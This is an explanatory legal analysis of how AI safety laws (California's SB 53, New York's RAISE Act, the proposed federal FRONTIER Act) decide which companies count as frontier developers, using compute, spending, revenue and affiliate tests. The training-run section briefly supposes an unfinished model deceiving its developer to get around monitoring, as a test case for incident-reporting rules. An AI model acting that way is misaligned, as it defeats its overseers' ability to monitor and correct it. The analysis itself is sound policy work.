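Ball and Ramakrishnan start with the weaknesses of training compute as a measure. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved on earlier models through reinforcement learning and by computing for longer when it answered a question. The computation used to answer questions isn't training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047 but could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

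Training compute is also getting harder to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the compute used for that work should count toward the total. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold would prefer whichever answer kept it under the limit.

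The business associations wanted a law that names the dangerous capabilities directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that experts still disagree about how to measure these capabilities, and that the capabilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Such a law would also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

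They are no more in favor of regulating uses, because users can seldom detect a flaw introduced when a model was trained, and rules on use apply to far more businesses. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a small firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad.

Some risks come from the company as a whole, and rules that apply to each model separately would miss them. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models secure. A capable AI agent with no dangerous biological knowledge might work with a weaker model that has it.

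Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. US law regulates many financial firms by features such as size, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines product by product, because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill already on the market more dangerous.

This is a good argument for imposing duties on companies, and SB 53 already follows it in part by requiring a large developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of models. But it doesn't show that spending is the right way to choose the companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's practical reasons for using spending are that a high threshold spares startups, concentrates scarce regulatory expertise on a few firms, and needs updating less often than a compute threshold. A high revenue threshold has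 much the same advantages.

Spending is a better measure of a company's ability to pay, which was the stronger of the two reasons that SB 53's supporters gave for the revenue tier. A company with $1 billion a year for AI research can afford to assess its models, whether the money comes from customers or investors. The hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million used earlier would be 0.5 per cent of that budget.

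### The proposed spending thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The work must aim at broadly capable models, comparable to or better than typical human cognition. The trigger has no separate compute or revenue test. Because planned spending counts, a newly funded laboratory could be covered in its first year.

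They offered the wording as an illustration and listed alternatives, including a threshold on compute spending alone. Another would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and also spend at least a set amount each year, which is SB 53's structure with spending in place of revenue. They thought mixed designs like this could be a sensible intermediate step, though they would keep some of the problems of counting compute.

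On the same day, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed limiting transparency rules to the largest developers. It gave two example thresholds that Anthropic had discussed internally, which were annual revenue "on the order of $100 million" or spending on the order of $1 billion a year on research and development or capital expenditure (long-lasting assets such as data centres). The proposal doesn't make clear whether meeting either threshold would be enough or whether lawmakers should choose between them. Later that month, Wiener's bill adopted Anthropic's $100 million revenue figure but left out the spending threshold.

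Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) is clearer. It covers developers that meet a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given members of Congress a private draft bill based on this framework.

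The investor David Sacks wrote in October that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objects to the lower compute threshold. But if the draft keeps the framework's other condition, it would not cover a startup that neither earns $500 million from AI nor spends $1 billion on research, however large its models.

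New York's legislature passed a different kind of spending test in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill applied to "large developers" that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. The total had no time limit, so a company that passed $100 million would stay above it.

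New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices, which excluded salaries and earlier experiments. An ordinary frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, so anyone who had trained one had already passed the $100 million total. The total therefore made a difference only for developers of distilled models, which are smaller models trained with the help of a larger one. A distilled model counted as a frontier model once its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. A company whose only compute cost was $6 million for distilling a frontier model would have had no duties, because it had not reached the $100 million total.

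New York later replaced this test with SB 53's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the change may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

Congress, by contrast, has moved toward counting spending. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026 placed its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The safety bill that came out of it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts spending as well as revenue, both over the preceding 36 months. It includes affiliates and repeats the calculation on the first day of every month.

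| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

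In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to substantial research investment would spare smaller innovators. A new Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That could leave the spending threshold too high, because more efficient training may let a developer build an equally dangerous model for less money.

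The bill would also displace much of SB 53, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names as one of the bill's targets. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### Two hypothetical companies

Suppose a laboratory has no sales and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, while a software firm has $600 million in annual sales and spends $150 million a year on such research. Both have trained a frontier model, and each final training run would have cost $120 million at cloud prices. Neither has affiliates or significant capital expenditure, and their sales and spending have been steady for three years.

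| Rule | Laboratory with no sales | Firm with $600 million in sales |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Lighter duties | Heavier duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's 2025 examples, if either is enough | Covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's 2026 framework | Covered | Covered only if more than $500 million of its sales come from AI |
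| FRONTIER Act | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger reverses SB 53's result by covering the laboratory and exempting a firm that has a frontier model and can plainly afford to comply. If the aim is to reach every well-resourced frontier developer, a test that companies can meet through either revenue or spending works better than one based on spending alone.

The FRONTIER Act puts neither company in its large tier, because a company must meet both of that tier's tests. The firm has spent only $450 million over three years, and the laboratory has spent $4.5 billion but has no revenue. The laboratory's exemption might not last long, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, which a modest paid product could earn. But a laboratory that never sold anything would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

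The RAISE result depends on how much the training run cost. If the firm had trained its model for $90 million, the model wouldn't have counted as a frontier model in New York, even though its training used more than 10^26 operations, and the firm would have had no duties under the act.

### Objections to counting spending

Outsiders can't easily check a private company's research budget or its revenue, though a law could require confidential reporting to a regulator. Still, accountants have more settled rules for revenue than for AI research. New York's original test relied partly on published computing prices, so anyone who knew how much computing time a training run had used could estimate the run's cost. But the developer made the assessment itself, and outsiders would often have had to guess the computing time.

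Companies might also try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing research costs among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this objection and reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Banking regulators, for example, ask whether firms are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an attempt at evasion would probably be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

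That answer addresses splitting costs between companies, but not spreading them over time. A laboratory that buys $1.2 billion of chips might record the cost as $300 million a year for four years. Whether its first-year spending counts as $1.2 billion or $300 million could decide whether it passes a $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts paid or incurred, regardless of how the accounts treat them, and its three-year period means a company gains less by delaying a payment for a few months.

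The bill is weaker on related companies because its definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only control through an intermediary and so might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake. Spending tests may also undercount computing power that a cloud partner supplies cheaply or free. New York's use of market prices would have avoided this problem.

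Revenue tests also encourage evasion. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies might structure their operations to avoid crossing SB 53's $500 million threshold.

A harder objection to answer is that a company's AI spending is difficult to separate from its other spending. The same engineers may work on a general-purpose model and a shopping recommendation system, and the same chips may both train models and serve customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would require someone to decide which of this work aims at human-level ability across many tasks. The FRONTIER Act counts AI development more broadly, which avoids that question but could include a carmaker's spending on self-driving software.

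These disputes wouldn't matter much for the hypothetical laboratory, which would still exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold if $400 million of its $1.5 billion budget didn't count. They would matter for a diversified company near the threshold. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting all revenue, but the problem arises twice under Anthropic's 2026 framework, which requires separate figures for AI revenue and AI research.

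Another objection is that such rules punish investment. In R Street's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), industry groups complained that an earlier version of New York's bill tied fines to compute spending and headcount, which "penalizes the very resources that drive AI research and development". The complaint is more convincing against fines that grow with spending than against a threshold that only decides who must publish a framework. A company spending just under $1 billion might delay some research to avoid the duties, but the cost of writing a framework would be a weak reason to do so.

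Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously the objection that a spending threshold could miss dangerous models built cheaply. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, companies well behind the frontier might make models that help people build biological weapons. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most advanced systems would bring risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for other developers. A separate set of company-based rules might work while only a manageable number of firms posed the risk, but they doubt this would last. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse.

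## When a company becomes a frontier developer

The first question under SB 53 is whether a company is a frontier developer, while revenue and spending tests mostly determine how extensive a developer's duties are. Subdivision (h) of section 22757.11 defines "frontier developer" in a single sentence. No court or state agency appears to have interpreted it, so how it applies to unfinished, shared or sold models is open to interpretation.

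### What the definition requires

In the text AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to do so.

"Has trained" covers completed training. It has no time limit, so it includes a company whose only frontier model dates from 2025, before the act took effect. "Initiated the training of" covers a run that has started but not finished, so a plan alone is not enough.

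The act doesn't define "train" or "initiate". The natural reading is that training begins when the model's weights first change, since buying processors and cleaning data only prepare for it. Laboratories do small trial runs to choose the settings for a large one. Those runs train other models, so they shouldn't count as initiating the large model's training unless the large run builds on their weights.

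The quantity that matters is the computing power the developer "has used" or "intends to use" to train the model. The second phrase suits a training run in progress, because the planned total can be counted instead of the actual one, while the first suits a finished model.

The better reading is that a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The difficulty is that subdivision (i) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. A model has used almost no computation on its first day of training, so strictly speaking it isn't yet a frontier model, and nobody can have initiated the training of one. On that reading, a company would become a frontier developer only when its total passed 10^26. But by then it would always "have used" the required amount, so the words "intends to use" would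 be redundant. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect.

Other parts of the act support this. Section 5(b) requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider how well a person can tell, before training begins, whether the law will apply, and favour earlier determinations where possible. A company knows its plans on the first day of training, but it can't be sure that the run will finish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described the bill in September 2025 as giving some scrutiny "from initial training of a foundation model all the way to post deployment".

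Elsewhere the committee's analysis paraphrases the definition more loosely, as a person who "has trained, or plans to train" a frontier model and has access to enough compute. Under that wording, a company with an approved plan and a computing contract would qualify before it had trained anything. But the analysis also copies the statutory definition almost word for word in its list of the bill's provisions, so the looser wording is probably just a summary. Courts can consult such analyses when a statute is unclear, but "initiated" is hard to read as "planned".

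Lawmakers could have avoided this puzzle with a separate rule for planned models, like the one in New York's RAISE bill as first printed in March 2025. That rule would have required anyone who "sets out to train" a model that would bring them under the law "if completed as planned" to write and publish a safety protocol before training started. SB 53 reaches a similar result for companies above the revenue line, but only through the intention clause.

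### One training run, from budget to release

Suppose a laboratory that has never trained a frontier model plans to train one using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Its 50,000 processors each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, or about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day in total. The run passes 10^26 operations after about 58 days and finishes after about 87. The table gives the duties that begin at each date, assuming the company's revenue stays on the same side of $500 million.

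| Date in 2027 | Event | Revenue at or below $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The board approves the budget | None | None |
| 1 March | First training step | No gagging of safety staff and no retaliation; notice of their rights | The same, plus a published framework that the company follows and an anonymous reporting channel |
| 27 April | The total passes 10^26 | Critical safety incidents become reportable | The same |
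| 15 June | Staff start using the model in their work | Nothing new | Summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| 1 September | Public release | Transparency report with the seven basic items | The same report, plus summaries of risk assessments |

The company becomes a frontier developer on 1 March, but its model doesn't become a frontier model until 27 April. Duties that depend on having a frontier model do not apply between those dates. If the unfinished model deceived its developer on 20 March to get around monitoring, the event would not literally meet the definition of a critical safety incident, which requires a frontier model. The same behaviour on 1 May could meet it if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

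A court could try to close that gap by treating the unfinished model as a frontier model throughout the act, but the intention clause appears only in the definition of a frontier developer. The act also encourages, but doesn't require, reports about foundation models that aren't frontier models, so the Legislature seems to have considered incidents below the threshold and left reporting them voluntary.

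The whistleblower rules apply from the first day because they also cover foundation models below the threshold. They would protect a safety engineer who warned the Attorney General on 20 March of a specific and substantial danger. It is less clear whether the ban on misleading statements applies that early. Part of it concerns a developer's frontier models, which this laboratory doesn't yet have, and part concerns the developer's "management of catastrophic risk", which the laboratory could misdescribe in March.

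For a company above the revenue line, the framework is the most demanding requirement. The act gives no grace period after a company qualifies, so the laboratory should have its framework ready on 1 March. As a first-time developer, it could reasonably argue that a framework must apply to its frontier models and that it has none until late April. The contents of a framework weaken that argument, because they include the security of unreleased weights and the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, which should be settled before a model is finished.

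If a court instead held that a company becomes a frontier developer only when it passes 10^26 operations, everything in this laboratory's 1 March row would move eight weeks later, to 27 April. The difference matters most to employees who see something alarming early in a training run, and to a large company that has put off writing its framework.

### Runs that don't go to plan

Suppose the laboratory abandons the run on 24 March, after using 4 × 10^25 operations. It initiated the training, but it has not used 10^26 operations and no longer intends to. Since "intends" is in the present tense, the laboratory probably stops being a frontier developer when it abandons the run. If intention were judged only at the start of the run, the laboratory would remain a frontier developer permanently without ever having had a frontier model.

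Ending the status early could weaken protection for whistleblowers. If an engineer reported a danger on 10 March and the company dismissed her in April, it could argue that it was no longer a frontier developer and that the ban on retaliation no longer applied. A court reading the act liberally might well reject this argument, since she relied on the protection when she spoke up. She might also have a claim under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code if she had reported a violation of law.

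A company that pauses a training run to fix a fault, rather than abandoning it, still intends to use the planned compute. Evidence of this intent would be ordinary company records, such as budgets, computing contracts and the run's settings. Outsiders can rarely see these records, so they would struggle to verify when a company became a frontier developer.

Now suppose the laboratory plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations but decides on 10 April to continue to 1.2 × 10^26 because the model is still improving. It has already initiated the training and now intends to pass the 10^26 threshold, so it becomes a frontier developer that day. If it instead passes the threshold through a counting mistake, it becomes a frontier developer at that point, because the words "has used" don't require knowledge or intent.

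If a company plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations but keeps the option of going further if the results are good, the act doesn't settle whether it intends to exceed the threshold. Companies therefore have some reason to describe their plans modestly. They gain little by doing so, because the benefit ends when the total crosses the threshold, and a large company that relied on it would then need a framework immediately.

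A company that trains one frontier model and never trains another seems to remain a frontier developer indefinitely, because it will always be true that it "has trained" one. *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, similarly advises that a company that qualifies because of a model remains subject to the act for that model even if its later compute use falls below the threshold. The guide cites no authority for this, but the act's wording supports it. Deleting the model wouldn't change the company's status, although it would leave the company with little to report.

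A frontier developer does not have to publish transparency reports for later models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It must still report critical safety incidents involving its earlier frontier model, and publish a new transparency report if it deploys a substantially modified version of that model. Its safety staff keep their whistleblower protections. If the company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must keep reviewing its frontier AI framework every year.

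The definition sets no time limit on "has trained", so it could eventually bring in companies that left the frontier long ago. The Legislature seems to have expected this problem, because it requires the Department of Technology to consider how to update the definition so that it applies to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". The department could recommend that the status lapse after some years without a new frontier model, but the Legislature would have to act on that advice.

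### When several companies share the work

Two companies can both be frontier developers because of the same model if each meets the definition, since the act doesn't limit a model to one developer.

A cloud provider usually wouldn't meet the definition of a frontier developer. It supplies the computers, but the customer chooses the data and design, starts the run and uses the rented computing power. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a developer as a person who "performs the initial training" of a covered model. It placed separate duties on operators of large computing clusters, such as assessing whether a prospective customer intended to train a covered model. SB 53 dropped those duties, and it would be odd if it treated cloud companies as developers merely for hosting a run. However, a cloud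 partner whose own researchers helped design and train the model would have a weaker argument that it isn't a developer.

A laboratory might instead pay a contractor to carry out the whole run. In the ordinary sense, the contractor trained the model. But the laboratory arguably "initiated the training" by ordering it and used the computing power by paying for it. If so, the word "initiated" both makes the law apply earlier and prevents a company from avoiding it by hiring someone else to do the training. SB 1047's word "performs" would have fit such a client less well.

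If a parent company's board only approves a subsidiary's budget, the subsidiary is the developer. If the parent decides to build the model, supplies the processors and directs the work, there is a good case that the parent initiated the training too. Common ownership alone doesn't make the parent a frontier developer, because the definition of "frontier developer" doesn't mention affiliates, unlike the definition of "large frontier developer".

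Joint training is the hardest arrangement to classify. If two independent laboratories each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to training one model, the model has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total and is a frontier model. But under subdivision (h), a developer's status depends on how much computing power "the person" has used or intends to use. Read literally, the subdivision leaves the model with no frontier developer, because neither laboratory has supplied enough by itself.

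A court could avoid that result by deciding that each partner used all of the computing power, because each wanted and benefited from the full run, or by treating the partnership as a single person. SB 1047 made the second approach easier by defining "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, combines the same broad definition of a person with California's definition of a frontier developer. SB 53 doesn't define "person" in this chapter, so two companies in California could argue that they aren't a single person. They probably couldn't make that argument in New York, and most judges would see it as an obvious attempt to evade the law.

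### Companies that build on someone else's model

The words "the person has used" matter even more when a company fine-tunes a model that another company trained. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of extra data, to improve it at a particular job. It often takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model.

Curl (2025) argues in the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the act seems to count the compute used to train the original model as well. Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, Curl suggests, it might technically become a frontier developer although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Airbnb and regulators might be unable to tell, because Alibaba had not disclosed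 how much compute it used to train Qwen.

Ignoring the original computation would create the opposite problem, because companies that build applications on AI models could fine-tune downloadable models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with limited oversight. Curl gives Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as examples of such companies.

As a compromise, Curl proposes that California count all the computation behind a model but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He concedes that this line is also ambiguous, since a travel company might employ several hundred AI researchers and someone would have to decide whether that was substantial. He also writes that the Department of Technology can update the definition, but the act only lets the department recommend a change to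 the Legislature.

Curl's worry about Airbnb rests on the rule in subdivision (i) for counting a model's compute. He doesn't discuss the requirement in subdivision (h) that the person itself has used, or intends to use, the necessary amount of compute. If Airbnb used 10^22 operations to adapt a model that took Alibaba 2 × 10^26 to train, the adapted model would be a frontier model, but Airbnb would have used only a tiny share of the total. On the most natural reading, Airbnb would not be a frontier developer.

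Subdivision (h) could instead be read to attribute all of a frontier model's training compute to anyone who fine-tunes it, because (h) refers to the specification in subdivision (i), which includes the original training run. But that reading gives little effect to the words "the person has used". It would also cover thousands of businesses that couldn't find out whether the law applied to them, which fits poorly with the aim of letting people know before they start training.

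If the personal reading is right, Airbnb isn't a frontier developer, but the gap that worries Curl exists. Cursor could adapt a very capable open model without becoming a frontier developer, as long as it used no more than 10^26 operations itself. Curl's proposal to narrow the definition to AI companies wouldn't cover Cursor unless the law also counted the original developer's computation toward Cursor's total.

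Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer, with duties of its own, only if its fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Airbnb's customer service project would have fallen far below that threshold.

In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in September, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wanted the bill to state that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". They argued that it would otherwise be unclear who was accountable. The enacted text contains no such exclusion.

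Their request for an exclusion makes sense if the company that modifies the model takes over the duties. But if that company has used too little compute to be a frontier developer, the exclusion would leave nobody with duties for the modified model. Without the exclusion, the original developer may still have to report an incident involving a version it has never seen, if that version still counts as one of "its frontier models" and the developer learns of the incident.

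### Mergers and sales of weights

When one company buys another's shares and keeps it as a subsidiary, the subsidiary remains the frontier developer because it trained the model, though the purchase can affect whose revenue counts. When two companies merge into one, the surviving company ordinarily takes over the other's liabilities. SB 53 has no rule for this case, but a court would probably treat the surviving company as having trained the model.

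A developer that sells only a frontier model's weights remains a frontier developer because it trained the model. The buyer doesn't become one by owning and operating the model, since it hasn't trained anything. It could become one by training the model much further or by training another frontier model.

The sale may itself be a deployment, because it makes the model available to a third party. In that case, the seller of a new model would have to publish a transparency report no later than the sale. The buyer could then release the model to millions of people without publishing anything under SB 53. But a buyer that was already a frontier developer because of another model must publish a report before it deploys "a new frontier model", and that phrase isn't limited to models it trained itself.

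Critical safety incidents could also go unreported after a model is sold. A buyer that isn't a frontier developer can report an incident as a member of the public but doesn't have to. The seller must report incidents involving "its frontier models", which may no longer describe a model it has sold outright. If the seller closed down after the sale, there might be nobody left with any duty.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 included a rule, since dropped, for developers that transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the recipient would then have become the "large developer" and taken on the law's duties from that point. A developer that kept some of the rights, or only licensed the model, would not have passed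 on its status.

That rule never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amending law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the earlier text with a close copy of SB 53's definitions and left out the rule on transferred rights. In place of that rule, it only requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and to renew it whenever ownership of the frontier model changes. The state would learn of a sale through this filing, but the sale would not make the buyer a developer.

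New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's office can adopt regulations to implement it, which may clear up some of these questions. California gave no agency a comparable power over SB 53's definitions, so a buyer's position there will stay uncertain until a court rules on it or the Legislature amends the act.

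## Whose revenue counts, and for which year

A frontier developer's tier depends on whether it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The text AGORA reproduces defines "affiliate" but not "control" or "annual gross revenues", and it sets no date for deciding who the affiliates are. These gaps matter for a laboratory with modest sales if it has a wealthy owner or investor, or if its sales are growing very fast. Google and Meta are far above $500 million on any reading, so the gaps don't affect their tier.

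### Parents, subsidiaries and sister companies

Suppose a holding company controls a media group and a shipping line. The media group controls a laboratory that has trained a frontier model, and the laboratory controls a small company that sells its chatbot. A venture fund owns 10% of the laboratory's shares.

| Company | Link to the laboratory | Does its revenue count? |
|---|---|---|
| Media group | Parent, which controls the laboratory directly | Yes |
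| Holding company | Controls the laboratory through an intermediary, the media group | Yes |
| Chatbot seller | Subsidiary, which the laboratory controls | Yes |
| Shipping line | Sister company, which has the same controller | Yes |
| Venture fund | Investor without control | No |

Control can pass through any number of intermediaries, and the person at the top can be an individual. If a private equity firm controlled both a laboratory and a supermarket chain, the supermarkets' sales would count even if the two businesses had never dealt with each other. The laboratory might have no claim on that money and might not know the amount.

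The act counts all of an affiliate's revenue, whatever the size of its stake. If a parent owns 60 per cent of a laboratory and controls it, the parent's entire revenue counts towards the laboratory's $500 million threshold. The duties apply only to the laboratory, because the parent hasn't trained a frontier model.

A laboratory with $300 million in revenue and a parent with $250 million would be a large frontier developer because their combined revenue of $550 million exceeds $500 million. If the second company were an investor without control, only the laboratory's $300 million would count, and the laboratory would have the lighter duties.

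### What counts as control

SB 53 defines an affiliate in nearly the same words as section 150 of California's Corporations Code and Rule 405 under the federal Securities Act of 1933, wording that American company lawyers have used for decades. Unlike SB 53, those laws also define control. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, has another definition of control in section 1798.140 of the Civil Code.

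| Source | Meaning of control |
|---|---|
| Corporations Code, section 160(a), the general rule | Power to direct a corporation's management and policies |
| Corporations Code, section 160(b), for certain reorganisations and sales of assets | More than 50 per cent of the voting power |
| Securities Act, Rule 405 | Power to direct management and policies, through votes, a contract or some other means |
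| California Consumer Privacy Act | More than 50 per cent of any class of voting shares, control over the election of most directors, or power to exercise a controlling influence over management |

Each of these definitions belongs to its own law, so none applies to SB 53 automatically. But courts often give familiar wording in a new statute its familiar meaning, so the most likely test of control is the power to direct management and policies. The Corporations Code uses the stricter majority test only where a provision expressly requires it, and SB 53 has no such provision.

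The choice of definition would matter for an investor with 40 per cent of a laboratory's votes when thousands of small shareholders hold the rest. That investor fails the majority test, but in practice it might win every vote and choose the directors, which could amount to control under the other three definitions. The case for control is weaker if an investor can only veto a sale of the company or an issue of new shares, because it can't direct the business.

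Unlike some other laws, SB 53 doesn't set an ownership percentage above which an owner is presumed to control a company. For example, the federal Investment Company Act of 1940, which regulates investment funds, presumes that someone who owns more than 25 per cent of a company's voting securities controls it, unless evidence shows otherwise.

Lawyers' early notes on the act give little help in deciding when one company controls another. DLA Piper (2025) and Latham & Watkins describe the affiliate test in nearly the statute's own words. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, advises companies to check whether their models and revenue meet the definitions, but it doesn't propose a test of control.

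### Amazon and Google in Anthropic, Microsoft in OpenAI

Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. After Anthropic's stock market listing, Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent, according to an amended filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both hold non-voting Class N shares. An earlier draft of the filing gave strategic partners "minimal voting rights", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

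Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Founder LLC and the trust would probably both count as affiliates, since two bodies can each have some form of control over a company, but neither has large sales to add to Anthropic's.

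On these facts, neither Amazon nor Google meets the majority test or chooses most of the directors. Their contracts are a better basis for arguing that they have control. Amazon would own 23.8 per cent if it converted all its notes (loans that can turn into shares), but Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon has chosen not to waive a cap on its ownership. Google's contract caps its stake at 15 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Neither arrangement gives the investor a vote, though Class N shares become ordinary voting shares when their owner sells them, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

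Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic's computing power. The *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes put Anthropic's planned spending at $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, regardless of how much it uses. A supplier on that scale has influence, but a customer's promise to pay doesn't by itself give the supplier power over the customer's policies, and using several suppliers limits what any one can demand. The better reading is that Anthropic is not an affiliate of either company, unless some other contract gives one of them a say in how Anthropic runs its business.

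Whether Microsoft controls OpenAI is a closer question. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 per cent of the new company, and later share sales have probably reduced that figure. OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the board. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had decided that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. A California court would apply its own test, but the foundation's power over the board suggests that it would also find that Microsoft does not control OpenAI.

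The two investor questions don't affect today's tiers, because Anthropic and OpenAI each earn far more than $500 million on their own. They would matter for a future laboratory that takes a large cloud company's money before it has many customers.

### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk's companies are an example of common control. His AI company, xAI, bought the social network X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025, and his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. IFR's *SpaceX purchase of xAI brings relief* (2026) describes xAI before the deal as SpaceX's "sister company", with Musk in control of both.

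SpaceX's own accounts support that description. According to Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika*, they treat the acquisitions as transactions between entities under common control and include the past results of xAI and X. Having told investors this, SpaceX would find it hard to tell the Attorney General the opposite. An accounting term doesn't settle the meaning of a word in SB 53, but the accounts are strong evidence.

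If xAI was a frontier developer when the act took effect on 1 January 2026, SpaceX's revenue therefore counted towards xAI's total a month before the acquisition. Jacobs's *SpaceX files for record-breaking IPO with rockets, AI, and Mars ambitions* puts the combined group's 2025 revenue at $18.7 billion. Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI* puts xAI's revenue, including X, at $3.2 billion. xAI was therefore above the $500 million threshold even without SpaceX's revenue, and the acquisition didn't change its tier.

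The acquisition changed SpaceX and xAI from sister companies under Musk's common control to parent and subsidiary. Nevada records list SpaceX as the "managing member" of xAI's holding company, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026). Musk still controls both companies through his 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns investors on its cover that he will be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes.

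Tesla is a harder case because Musk runs it as chief executive but doesn't hold most of its votes. It is not an affiliate of xAI on a majority test, but it might be one if control means the power to direct management. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk, with about 22 per cent of the votes, had controlled Tesla at least for the purpose of his own 2018 pay award. The state's Supreme Court later restored the award because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy. Tesla's status doesn't affect xAI's tier, but it could decide the tier of a new laboratory that Musk founded and kept separate if he had no other large companies.

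### What "annual gross revenues" includes

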